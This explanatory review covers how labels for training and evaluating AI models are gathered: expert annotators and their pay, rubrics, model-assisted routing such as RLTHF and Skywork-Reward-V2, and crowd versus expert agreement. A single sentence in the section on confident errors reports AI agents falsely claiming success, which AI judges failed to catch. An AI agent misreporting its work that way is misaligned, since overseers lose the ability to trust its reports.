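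Cen and colleagues trained their own annotators to write detailed descriptions of about 4,000 video clips, each lasting around six seconds. They recruited mainly people who made films, games or motion graphics, and taught them to recognise features such as camera movement and focus. A new annotator needed between six weeks and three months of paid training to score at least 90% on exams. More than 600 people applied, of whom about 20 wrote descriptions and about eight became reviewers.

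The annotators then critiqued a model's draft, listing its mistakes and how to correct them. The model revised the draft, and the annotators repeated the process if anything was still wrong. Describing a clip this way took 15 minutes, the same time crowdworkers in a pilot needed to write a description from scratch. The crowdworkers' descriptions averaged 110 words and the experts' 405, so the model's draft let experts cover much more in the same time.

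Training cost more than any other part of the project, and Cen and colleagues say it was the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 clips. This is plausible, because describing 4,000 clips at 15 minutes each takes 1,000 hours, and training 20 people would take just as long if each trained for 50 hours, little more than a week of full-time work. If the same people had described 40,000 clips, training would have cost a tenth as much per clip.

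The pay scheme rewarded reviewers for finding mistakes. Captioners started at $30 for ten clips, earned $5 more for very accurate work and lost up to $15 for poor work. Reviewers started at $15 and could earn up to $35, depending on how inaccurate the captioner's work was. The two payments always added up to $50, so any money the captioner lost went to the reviewer.

This gave reviewers a reason to read closely, but also to invent mistakes. Captioners could therefore appeal to the managers, who also checked reviewers' work at random. If the managers found serious problems, the reviewer had to redo the batch, and three such incidents led to suspension. A captioner who spent the full 15 minutes on each clip would earn $12 an hour, or $14 with the bonus. Surge AI's experts were paid about twenty times as much.

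Review made the data more useful for training. Cen and colleagues trained one model on unreviewed critiques and another on the reviewed versions, then tested how often each picked the better of two descriptions. Accuracy was 73.1% for the first model and 89.8% for the second. The test descriptions had probably gone through review as well, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the reviewers' preferences. Still, a difference of almost 17 percentage points is a good reason to pay a second expert.

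### Writing standards for others to apply

An expert who judges answers directly has to review each one. Experts can instead write down their criteria for judging an answer, which other people or models can then apply to many more answers.

Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to judge one answer to a question, or two hours to write and test criteria that a model can apply to every answer. The expert then audits one in ten of the model's judgements, spending 30 minutes on each. Writing criteria and auditing takes less of the expert's time than direct judgement only if there are at least five answers. For a hundred answers, it takes seven hours instead of 50.

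Chen and colleagues use expert-approved reference answers to judge legal answers. Each reference answer separates required information from helpful information, so an answer loses no credit for omitting a supporting case that a lawyer could do without. A model turns the required part into a list of criteria and checks whether the answer meets each one. It separately checks whether the full reference supports the answer's claims. The combined scores correlated at 0.78 with the judgements of four legal experts, compared with 0.35 when a model gave each answer a single overall score.

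Legal experts also audited the criteria and found that 11.95% needed revision. Only 54.5% of questions had criteria that needed no changes, which is roughly what a 12% error rate would produce with about five criteria per question. Occasional bad criteria may be tolerable in an average over many questions, but they matter more when one question decides whether a model passes, or when a developer trains a model to satisfy the criteria.

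Goldfarb and colleagues use experts at three stages. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, first judge model outputs in interviews and explain what they noticed. A small internal team turns the interviews into written standards with rating scales. A mostly separate group of experts then applies the standards to a set of outputs, and the researchers adjust an AI judge until its verdicts match the experts'. The researchers keep the standards fixed during this last stage so that they can't improve agreement by changing the standards to suit the judge.

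They tested this method on AI-written answers about the news. Two experts who rated the answers for neutrality reached an alpha of 0.72, and the AI judge scored an F of 0.86 against their agreed labels. Judges without this preparation did much worse on a related test of source quality. These results show that a model can learn to apply a written standard about as consistently as experts do, but not that the standard is right, which is harder to test for neutrality than for a medical diagnosis.

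Someone following written criteria may also miss a fault that nobody anticipated, which an expert reading the answer directly can notice. Having experts audit a sample of answers in full helps, provided they read each answer before seeing its score. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) takes the same precaution when it asks experts to explain difficult cases so that a model can improve the labelling instructions. The experts see neither the models' labels nor the label that led the researchers to select the case.

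### Cost, scarcity and small samples

The most obvious objection to expert review is that it produces very little data for the money, and small samples make results imprecise. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* plans for experts to label 60 agent runs. If they agree with an automated judge on 80% of those, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 90%. Even with the 284 recordings in Sun and colleagues' hard subset, the best model's score has a margin of error of about five points either way, and it was only 2.4 points above the second-best score.

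Supporters can reply that many bad labels give a precise but wrong answer. Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a fault that only experts can reliably see, and crowdworkers notice a quarter of these faults. If crowdworkers judge 10,000 answers, they will report that about 5% are faulty, and judging another 10,000 will not change that. If experts judge 200 answers and recognise every fault, their estimate will usually fall between 14% and 26%, which is a wide range but includes the true figure.

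This reply is strong when the developer wants to measure how often a model fails, but weaker for training data, where a model may learn more from thousands of imperfect examples than from 200 reliable ones. A sensible compromise is to reserve experts for evaluation data, as *QA-Align* did with its arbitrated judgements.

A shortage of experts is harder to overcome with money. A project that needs three experts in each of 30 subjects may have to find 90 people, some of whom will have only a few items to judge. Cen and colleagues found that some highly motivated people without a professional background could reach a professional level after more than three months of training, but this group included some of the researchers themselves. Training can probably produce experts much more easily in narrow visual skills, such as describing camera movements, than in fields with long qualifications,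 such as medicine.

Small groups also come from a narrow range of backgrounds. Six computer science students read all the recordings for *OSReward*, and two people labelled the reactions for *FREA*. Experts with the same training may share blind spots that discussion among them won't expose. For this reason, Goldfarb and colleagues try to recruit people with different professional and political perspectives. That seems most important for subjects such as news and politics. Judgements about whether a chemical reaction works depend less on who is asked, although chemists can still share a mistaken belief.

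Finally, experience does not always produce good judgement. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable only when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback on whether earlier judgements were right. Long-range political forecasting is a standard example of a field where experts do badly. In many studies, simple rules have also made better predictions than clinicians who relied on unstructured judgement.

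Goldfarb and colleagues take this as a reason to give experts explicit procedures. The same research also suggests checking what feedback an expert has had on past judgements before paying for new ones. A doctor often learns whether a diagnosis was correct, and a programmer finds out whether the code runs. Someone who rates news articles for neutrality may work for decades without getting a result that could show the ratings were wrong.

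## The case for letting models settle the easy items

Expert time is wasted on an item that a language model would have judged correctly. Supporters of routing argue that models now judge short, easy items as well as crowdworkers do, so people should see only the items on which models are unreliable. According to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, models increasingly handle the simple annotation that once required large crowds, and the open question is how to use a small amount of expert time. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models agreed with trained coders more often than crowdworkers did, which supports the claim that models can handle simple annotation.

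### How routing works

1. A model labels every item.
2. A signal, such as low confidence, marks the doubtful labels.
3. People judge the marked items, and their labels replace the model's.
4. The developer uses the corrections to retrain the model or improve its instructions, and the model labels the remaining items again.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference comparisons to label. Crowdworkers get 90% of them right at 50 cents each, and a model gets 88% right at 5 cents each. The model labels everything, and crowdworkers then judge the 1,500 items that the signal marks, which include 600 of the model's 1,200 errors. These items are harder for people too, so crowdworkers get only 80% of them right. That leaves 600 errors among the items that nobody checked and 300 among those that crowdworkers judged, so 91% of the labels are right. The total cost is $1,250, compared with $5,000 for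 having crowdworkers judge everything.

In general, if the model is wrong on a share e of all items, and people judge a share b, then

remaining error rate = e − b × (v − h),

where v is the share of the marked items that the model got wrong and h is the share of them that people get wrong. Here that is 0.12 − 0.15 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.09. A better signal raises v.

If people were also wrong on 40% of the marked items, the $750 spent on them would not make the labels more accurate. A developer should therefore try to predict how much a human judgement would improve the label, which is different from how uncertain the model is. One way is to have people and the model label the same sample, then check both against trusted answers for each kind of item. If both do little better than chance on pairs of nearly identical summaries, the developer can leave those to the model. If clinicians are right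 about doses much more often than the model, questions about doses should go to clinicians even when the model is fairly confident. People sometimes call this mixture of human and model labels "hybrid preferences".

### Three kinds of signal

The easiest signal to collect is stated confidence, because any chatbot can supply it. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six classification tasks, such as naming the model of a car in a photograph or detecting irony in a tweet. GPT-4o labelled the items, and a critic model estimated the probability that each label was wrong. Critics usually found errors more efficiently when they reasoned step by step before giving a number. The best critic was typically a different model from the labeller, although GPT-4o did nearly as well at criticising its own labels.

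A developer with access to the critic's internal probabilities can use those instead of its stated estimate. The critic answers "yes" or "no" to whether the label is wrong, and the signal is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Lin and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how unlikely the critic's written reasoning was according to its own probabilities. These internal signals beat the best stated estimates on only two of the six tasks. They were available only for open models, which were weaker critics at the time.

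The second kind of signal comes from a reward model. The model must be trained, but it can show that a label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the dataset, which a critic can't detect from a single item.

The third is disagreement among models. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* measures it as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n,

where n is the number of models, p is the share of them choosing a given label, and the sum covers every label chosen. With six models, D is 0 if all agree, 0.25 if one dissents, 0.39 if they split three against three and 1 if all six differ. On 825 remarks by tutors that experts had already labelled, the majority verdict of three models became less accurate as their disagreement grew. Models from different companies varied much more than a single company's models did, and telling a model to imitate a particular expert made little difference. The drawback is that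 six models have to label everything.

None of these studies compares all three signals on the same items, so the choice depends mostly on what the developer already has. Stated confidence is a sensible default for a small project, and a reward model makes more sense for a developer who has to train one anyway.

### RLTHF and the 6–7% claim

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to choose which preference comparisons people should see. GPT-4o labelled all the comparisons first, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. For each pair they then calculated

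score gap = r(answer GPT-4o chose) − r(answer GPT-4o rejected),

and sorted the pairs by this gap. A reward model can disagree with some of its own training labels because it has to fit one set of scores to all of them. If GPT-4o usually preferred honest answers but chose a dishonest one in a few pairs, those pairs will tend to have small or negative gaps.

The researchers kept GPT-4o's label where the gap was large and positive, and reversed it without human input where the gap was equally large but negative. People started labelling at the edge of the reversed region and worked upwards. If strong agreement ended at a gap of 3, for example, the method would reverse labels below −3 and people would start at −3.

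In each round, humans labelled 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. The next reward model was trained on these labels and on GPT-4o's more reliable ones, with a margin of doubtful labels left out. Each human label counted four times so that the far more numerous model labels would not outweigh the human ones. After several rounds, the latest reward model labelled the entire dataset.

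Xu and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 conversations and on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. On the conversations, human labels for 6% of the data (about 9,700 labels) raised accuracy on new comparisons from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On the summaries, labels for 7% (about 6,500) raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen items improved accuracy only about a sixteenth as much on the conversations and a fifth as much on the summaries.

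However, the "human effort" in this experiment was simulated using labels from the existing datasets. The researchers believed many of the original labels were mistakes, so they first trained a reward model on all of them and reversed each label it disagreed with. This changed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. Because a reward model could predict the final labels, they were probably easier for RLTHF to recover than fresh human judgements would be. Producing the altered labels also required a complete set of human labels, which a developer with a new dataset wouldn't have.

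By this standard, the original annotators were right on 75% of conversations and 80% of summaries, almost the same as GPT-4o. This somewhat supports the view that models match crowds on short comparisons, though a reward model determined which of the crowd's labels counted as wrong.

The researchers also trained chatbots on the different sets of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, then judged how often each chatbot's answers beat those of a model trained only on demonstrations.

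| Labels used for training | Conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o's labels with some random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Altered human labels for everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF did best on both datasets, but the differences on summaries are small, and a model used as the judge may be biased towards labels that models can easily predict. The result supports choosing items carefully more strongly than it supports the figure of 6–7%.

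How the developer uses the corrections also matters. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds raised accuracy on the conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra weight and the margin, the corrections brought almost no benefit, and accuracy reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% without human labels.

### Human guidance for 26 million comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered a much larger collection, 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, most of them written and labelled by models. Fewer than 20 trained annotators helped sort the good labels from the bad. Each judgement took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team made 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000.

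In each of the first stage's eight rounds, the researchers tested the current reward model on pairs that people had labelled. For every pair it got wrong, they found up to eight similar pairs in the unchecked collection. For pairs it got right, they found fewer the more confident it was, with four at a probability of 60% and one at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples, so people influenced many labels on items they never saw.

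The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained a second reward model only on pairs that people had verified. They kept an existing label if this model agreed with it and either the first reward model or the language models did too. About 26 million pairs remained at the end of the process.

Quantity alone was nearly worthless. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs failed to raise the reward model's average benchmark score above that of the starting model. The first stage shows how much the human guidance contributed:

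| Data after eight rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uncurated | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

The type of human judgement mattered too. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had a task description, a guideline for the item, search engines and language models improved it by 3.2. These annotators could have a model run code or explain a specialist point, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Paying for quick, unaided votes on the doubtful items might therefore have achieved very little.

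The study gives mixed support to the claim that models can replace crowds. On objective pairs, language models without human guidance matched the project's careful human labels 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people without model assistance. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63% and 76%. With human curation and examples, the models reached 93% on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones. Unguided models would probably do better today, because much stronger models now exist and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the best reasoning models of 2025 over the whole collection.

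The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. This makes sense for training a general reward model, but it doesn't show how to label the contested comparisons that routing is supposed to reserve for people.

### Improving the rules instead of the labels

Experts can also help improve the models' instructions instead of correcting individual labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* tests this on transcripts of mathematics tutoring. Two education experts drafted rules for sorting tutors' remarks into 29 teaching moves, or none of them. Six models applied the draft to 6,595 remarks, and the researchers used the models' disagreements to find the rules that needed work.

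They tried three ways of getting help from the experts. In the first, a model proposed new wording and the experts accepted, rejected or edited it. In the second, a model turned recurring disagreements into questions, such as how to tell two similar moves apart, then revised the rules from the experts' answers. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, and a model wrote the rules from those explanations. The six models then applied each version of the rules to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled.

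| Source of the rules | Hours per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | – | 53.4% |
| Model's revision, no expert input | 0 | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revision | 0.9 | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 | 57.8% |

(The ranges cover different ways of combining the experts' input with the rest of the rules. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including labelling the test remarks.)

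Editing failed, probably because the model had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose, and its guesses shaped the text the experts read. When the experts judged actual remarks, the model learned their decision and the reason for it. The 120 explained labels led to about 460 more correct labels on the test remarks than the first draft did. The improvement was largest for the moves that had caused the most disagreement, where the F score rose from 0.295 to 0.568.

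But the experts had already spent six months on these transcripts, so the three hours drew on knowledge that newcomers would lack. They also edited first and explained last, and the editing covered different moves. Even with the best rules, the models disagreed with the experts on about a third of the remarks, which would be too many for most purposes. The study is a good reason to try asking for explanations, but with one project and two experts, it can't show that three hours would replace months of work elsewhere.

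### How many items people need to review

If a model gets 12% of labels wrong, people have to review at least 12% of the items to correct them all. That minimum is enough only if every label marked for review is wrong and the reviewers never make mistakes. If only 40% of the marked labels are wrong, reviewing 12% of the items leaves an error rate of 7.2%, even with perfect reviewers.

Lin and colleagues used this minimum as their starting budget. It ranged from 9.6% of the items for car photographs to 33.8% for irony, so their reported saving of "up to 90%" applies to the easiest case. For five of the six tasks, models trained on the partly corrected labels came within two percentage points of models trained on human labels. Without corrections, the gaps were 2.9 to 10.2 points.

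The remaining gap came from errors that the critic missed. A 10% buffer, apparently of the whole dataset, nearly closed the gap on four tasks and reduced it considerably on the other two. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the model's accuracy on a small sample, then reviewing a share of items equal to its error rate plus a buffer. For irony, that would be about 44% of the items.

People found the most errors early in their review because the critic ranked obvious mistakes highest. They found fewer and fewer as they continued, and on most tasks they could reach perfect labels only by reviewing everything. All six tasks had a fixed list of possible answers. Errors in long written answers may be harder for a critic to detect, which would require a larger buffer.

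### Errors made with confidence

In the example of 10,000 comparisons, 600 of the 900 remaining errors were in labels that nobody checked. Opponents of routing consider these the most dangerous errors because the process never sends them to a person. If a model strongly associates many references with reliability, its stated confidence in answers that have them will be high, and a reward model trained on its choices will show a large score gap in their favor.

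Disagreement between models won't flag an item if they all make the same mistake, as Sun and colleagues' AI judges often did when an agent falsely claimed success. In the tutoring project, the moves with the least disagreement had an F score of only 0.66 under the first draft of the rules, so models often agreed on labels the experts rejected.

Retraining can make matters worse because RLTHF adds confident labels to the next round's training data, so consistent errors can carry over. It also reverses some labels automatically, which could erase correct but unusual judgements, and where people's tastes differ, a minority's preference may look exactly like a mistake.

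Supporters reply that the developer can audit a random sample of the confident labels. In the example, checking 300 of the 8,500 unmarked items would cost $150 and find about 21 errors, from which the developer could estimate a total of between 350 and 850. If most of the 21 involve answers with references, the developer can send all such answers to people, whatever the model's confidence. If crowdworkers are misled by the same references, experts need to do the audit.

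Audits of this kind have found differences between filters. When Liu and colleagues had people check random pairs from their second stage, people agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. When an older reward model did the filtering, the figures were 69% and 57%, so people agreed with its reversals only slightly more often than chance. People still disputed 14% of the labels the better system kept, which is a lot for data that no person would otherwise have seen.

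Xu and colleagues include a much smaller check, meant to catch a badly written prompt or an unsuitable model. People judge less than 0.1% of the data, all from the region where the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o. For the conversations, that is at most about 160 items. A sample of that size could reveal a general misunderstanding but would probably miss an error that affects one label in a thousand.

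An audit sample is less useful for training than for measurement. Lin and colleagues gave more suspicious items a higher chance of review, then weighted each reviewed item by 1 divided by its chance. An item with a 1% chance of review counted 100 times, to represent similar items that nobody had reviewed. This removes bias in theory, but a few items with tiny chances can dominate the training. On the car photographs, the resulting model was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 86.0% when people reviewed the most suspicious labels instead. It is safer to correct the most suspicious labels for training and keep a separate random sample to estimate how many errors remain.

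## Can many ordinary judgements replace an expert's?

A developer counting the errors in a random sample needs trusted labels to compare it with, and these usually come from an expert. Supporters of crowds think several crowdworkers could often replace the expert. They expect crowdworkers to make different mistakes, so the combined label should approach the expert's as votes accumulate. Opponents expect the same features of an item to mislead most crowdworkers, so the combined label would approach a shared mistake instead.

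A majority vote can replace an expert's judgement only if most crowdworkers would judge the item correctly. Snow and colleagues showed that ten or fewer crowdworkers could usually match an expert on tasks that come naturally to most people, so the dispute is mainly about tasks that don't come naturally.

### Fourteen political-science studies

For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three Ph.D. students in political science took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a passage from a United Nations speech presents climate change as a security threat. They labelled 100 texts per study, working separately and without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts under the same written rules.

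The students then recruited 165 crowdworkers in the United States. Each crowdworker judged 20 texts from one study, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The median time for the whole survey, including reading the rules, was 12.8 minutes, or less than 40 seconds per text. Two specialists with doctorates judged the same 20 texts for the study on climate security, and three did so for the study on fiscal policy.

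| Pair of annotators | Same answer where models agreed | Same answer where models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93% | 60% |
| Two Ph.D. students | 93% | 60% |
| Specialist and Ph.D. student | 90% | 56% |
| Specialist and crowdworker | 68% | 66% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60% | 66% |

The specialists and students found the texts in the middle column clear, so ambiguity can't explain why the crowdworkers disagreed so much on them. Chance would give at least 50%, so 60% is a poor result. The crowdworkers had passed attention checks, but they may still have skimmed the texts or misunderstood the rules.

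However, these figures compare individuals, and supporters of crowds propose using the majority label. If the specialist's label is right, each crowdworker is right on 68.3% of the clear texts. If their errors were independent, two crowdworkers would agree on 0.683² + 0.317² = 56.7% of texts. They actually agreed on 60.4%, which implies a correlation of about 0.09 between their errors. By the formula for the effective number of votes, ten votes are equivalent to between five and six independent ones, and their majority would match a specialist a little over 80% of the time.

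This rough estimate from 20 texts suggests that the crowdworkers' errors came more from carelessness than from being consistently wrong. A larger crowd would probably have come closer to the specialists' judgements, although a single Ph.D. student matched the specialists 90% of the time.

A crowd's average can be useful even when its members agree poorly. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well chatbot answers supported human agency, with about five judgements per answer. Agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.32 between individual crowdworkers and the average of the others, but 0.58 between a language model and the crowd's average. But when the researchers inspected disagreements between the model and the crowd, they tended to side with the model, so the crowd's averages probably still contained some errors.

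### A crowd that matched an expert

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) got much better results from crowdworkers who judged whether German TikTok comments (median length 13 words) were hostile to immigrants. In a pilot, ten people answered this as a single question and their agreement was low (kappa 0.175), partly because they differed on what counted as attacking immigrants and what counted as criticising immigration policy.

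The researchers therefore asked whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The researchers also recruited eight new crowdworkers and kept six after a qualification round. Alpha for the final labels was between 0.43 and 0.49.

An expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, which came from three or six people per comment.

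| Crowd's votes | Comments | Expert agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 81 | 96.3% |
| Split | 39 | 71.8% |
| All | 120 | 88.3% |

On this evidence, a developer could accept the unanimous labels and send the expert only the comments on which the labels were split. That would cut the expert's work by two-thirds, and the final labels would match the expert's on 117 of the 120 comments.

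On average, 84.6% of the individual crowdworkers gave the same label as the expert, and taking the majority vote added less than four percentage points. With three independent votes of that accuracy, the majority would have matched the expert 93.6% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be chance, but the crowdworkers probably made some of the same errors or shared a reading of the rules that the expert rejected.

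The better results probably owe more to the voters and their task. These crowdworkers had passed a test, worked for about four hours each and answered two narrow questions about very short comments. That makes them more like a small trained team than the crowd in the political-science study, whose members judged only 20 texts each.

Unanimity is also less reassuring when annotators share a bias. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers focused on a message's apparent intent, while experts focused on what it expressed. If crowdworkers overrate every message by half a point, their average rating will also be half a point too high.

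A constant bias like this is harmless when the developer only wants to know which message is better. Otherwise, the developer can estimate the bias from a sample that experts have rated and subtract it. Neither method works if crowdworkers overrate some messages more than others, such as those that sound warm but ignore the person's problem.

A panel of models used in place of a crowd can also share errors. *LLMAdBench* (2026) pooled the votes of eight models in a test based on human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. Five agreed especially closely with one another, and the panel's vote was less accurate than a single small model trained on human preferences.

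### Quality and cost on two versions of a task

In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) compared four sources of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simple version, annotators chose which aspect of the restaurant an opinion was about, such as the food or the service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named what the opinion was about.

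Three crowdworkers and three students labelled each sentence in each version, and the researchers took majority votes. A language model labelled each sentence five times, again with a majority vote. The expert worked alone and revised existing labels. The researchers then trained models on each set and tested them against a separate answer key. The table shows F scores out of 100 for one of the models they trained.

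| Source of labels | Agreement within group: simple | Agreement within group: harder | Trained model: simple | Trained model: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 97.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

On the simple version, the source of the labels made very little difference. On the harder one, the crowd's labels produced the worst results with all four training methods tested, and the expert's produced the best with three. The fourth method used the same language model that had written one of the sets of labels.

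The crowd did poorly on the harder version partly because of how the researchers combined the answers. They kept a label only if at least two of the three people had marked exactly the same words, and crowdworkers often marked phrases that were too long or broke a phrase into pieces. This rule discarded many labels, including some where people probably agreed about the opinion itself. A method that measures the distance between answers might have saved some of them. The expert also had the advantage of having helped prepare the original dataset, and probably followed much the same conventions as the people who wrote the answer key.

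Two students labelled every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Agreement collapsed in two of the five batches, which suggests that each of those two batches had one of these students and that the other two annotators could outvote the mistake. If both students had labelled the same batch, their mistake would have won the majority vote. The researchers later added a warning to the crowdworkers' instructions, which prevents this kind of error with less work than collecting extra votes.

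Three crowd judgements per sentence cost £0.41. Donhauser and colleagues reported that the language model cost at most a quarter of a US cent per sentence on their own hardware, and estimated that an expensive commercial model would cost 36 cents. The students received course credit and took several weeks. The expert revised existing labels in several hours, but would have needed much longer to label the sentences from scratch.

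Hakimi and colleagues found a similar gap in cost, with human labels at 8.3 cents each and GPT-5.2 labels at about a tenth of a cent. A classifier trained on the model's labels for nearly 25,000 comments also beat one trained on 3,800 human labels, even though both were scored against the crowd's majority votes. For labelling short items as training data, the main alternative to a crowd may therefore be a cheap model rather than an expert.

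### How often the expert is right

All these comparisons treat the expert's label as correct. Suppose instead that every item has a right answer, that each expert gives it with probability a, and that their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, two experts will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 93% then means that each expert is right about 96% of the time, while agreement of 60%, as on the political texts that divided the models, means about 72%. Even a perfect annotator would therefore have matched a given specialist on only about 72% of those texts. Crowdworkers matched specialists 66% of the time, slightly more often than the specialists matched each other. Their low agreement with specialists therefore doesn't show that the crowdworkers were wrong, though there were too few texts to show that they were better.

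Detailed instructions don't always make experts agree. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the Ph.D. students also replicated studies that had detailed rules written by the original researchers. Two of these studies had separate labels available from several original annotators, whose agreement averaged alphas of only 0.45 and 0.56.

Experts can disagree just as much after reading carefully. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with advanced degrees to rank reports that AI research tools had written to answer scientific questions. Comparing three reports took an expert 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $25. Two experts comparing the same two reports gave the same verdict 55.0% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict.

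The agreement rate depended heavily on which tools the experts were comparing.

| Reports compared | Experts gave the same verdict |
|---|---|
| All six tools | 55.0% |
| Two of the best tools, close in quality | 55.3% |
| A high-ranked and a low-ranked tool | 73.1% |

If a crowd matches an expert 55% of the time, that may be as good as another expert would do on close pairs, but poor on pairs with a clear difference. Anyone who compares a crowd with an expert should report how often two experts agree on the same items.

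Many of the disagreements were mild, with one expert choosing a report and the other calling the pair a tie. When Hwang and colleagues scored these cases more leniently, agreement rose to 82.9%. They say they gave them half credit, but that could have raised agreement to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. If so, the experts chose opposite reports in only about 17% of pairs.

The experts also valued different things in a report. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases where a model had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. They kept their original judgement in only 15–17% of cases. In the rest, they either adopted the model's answer or said the difference was subjective. Seeing the model's reasons in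 some cases may have persuaded them too easily, but their original judgements were clearly open to dispute.

### Separating error from a difference of view

Asking people to judge the same items again helps separate mistakes from differences of view. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to one of their past questions. One of the answers used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time.

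People repeated 73.9% of the choices they had originally called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The sample is small, so the true overall repeat rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 77%. But the researchers had chosen pairs of answers that differed substantially.

The formula for two experts also applies to one person judging the same comparison on two occasions. If people have a lasting preference and express it 80% of the time, they will make the same choice both times on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. Two such people with the same tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. Agreement of 68% between annotators is therefore not evidence that their tastes differ, unless each annotator is known to repeat their own choices more often than that.

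Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to find out whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the form of the task. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, on another occasion, chose the better one in each pair. Two students judged each item, and the instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant.

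In the direct comparison, the two students gave the same preference 59% of the time. A student's choices matched the preferences implied by that student's own ratings about as often, 60% of the time.

Few items caused strong disagreement in both forms. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that the sets are identical. It would have been about 0.11 if the sets had been unrelated, so some items were more prone to disagreement than others. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore go a little too far in concluding that disagreement depends more on the annotators and the form of the task than on the items. Random slips would also make the overlap small, and the researchers didn't have students repeat the same form of the task to measure them.

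On the political texts, by contrast, students, specialists and models tended to disagree on the same items. One likely reason is that they all answered the same question under the same rules, so an unclear rule affected all of them. When the Ph.D. students rewrote the rules for one study, their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts. Routing by model disagreement can help find unclear rules, but the developer then has to fix the wording instead of collecting more votes.

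### Facts and tastes need different samples

If one expert reliably knows the answer to a factual question, the developer needs other people only to catch that expert's mistakes. A varied group helps when its members make different errors, but it does not need to resemble the population.

For matters of taste, the developer usually wants to know what share of people prefer something. A writing expert can explain why a blunt answer is clearer, but can't tell by introspection what share of users would prefer a gentle one. A random sample of 100 users estimates that share to within about ten percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 to within about three.

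Inconsistency distorts the result even in a large sample. Suppose 70% of users prefer the gentle answer, and everyone expresses their lasting preference 80% of the time. The gentle answer will get 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the votes. Asking more people will make the 62% more precise without bringing it closer to 70%. If the developer has measured how often people repeat themselves, they can recover the true share as (0.62 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.7.

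Reducing the votes to one winning label discards the 30%. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) cites research showing that majority voting can erase important differences between annotators, and applies the same concern to experts. It treats disagreement among experts on subjective questions as something to study, not just noise to remove.

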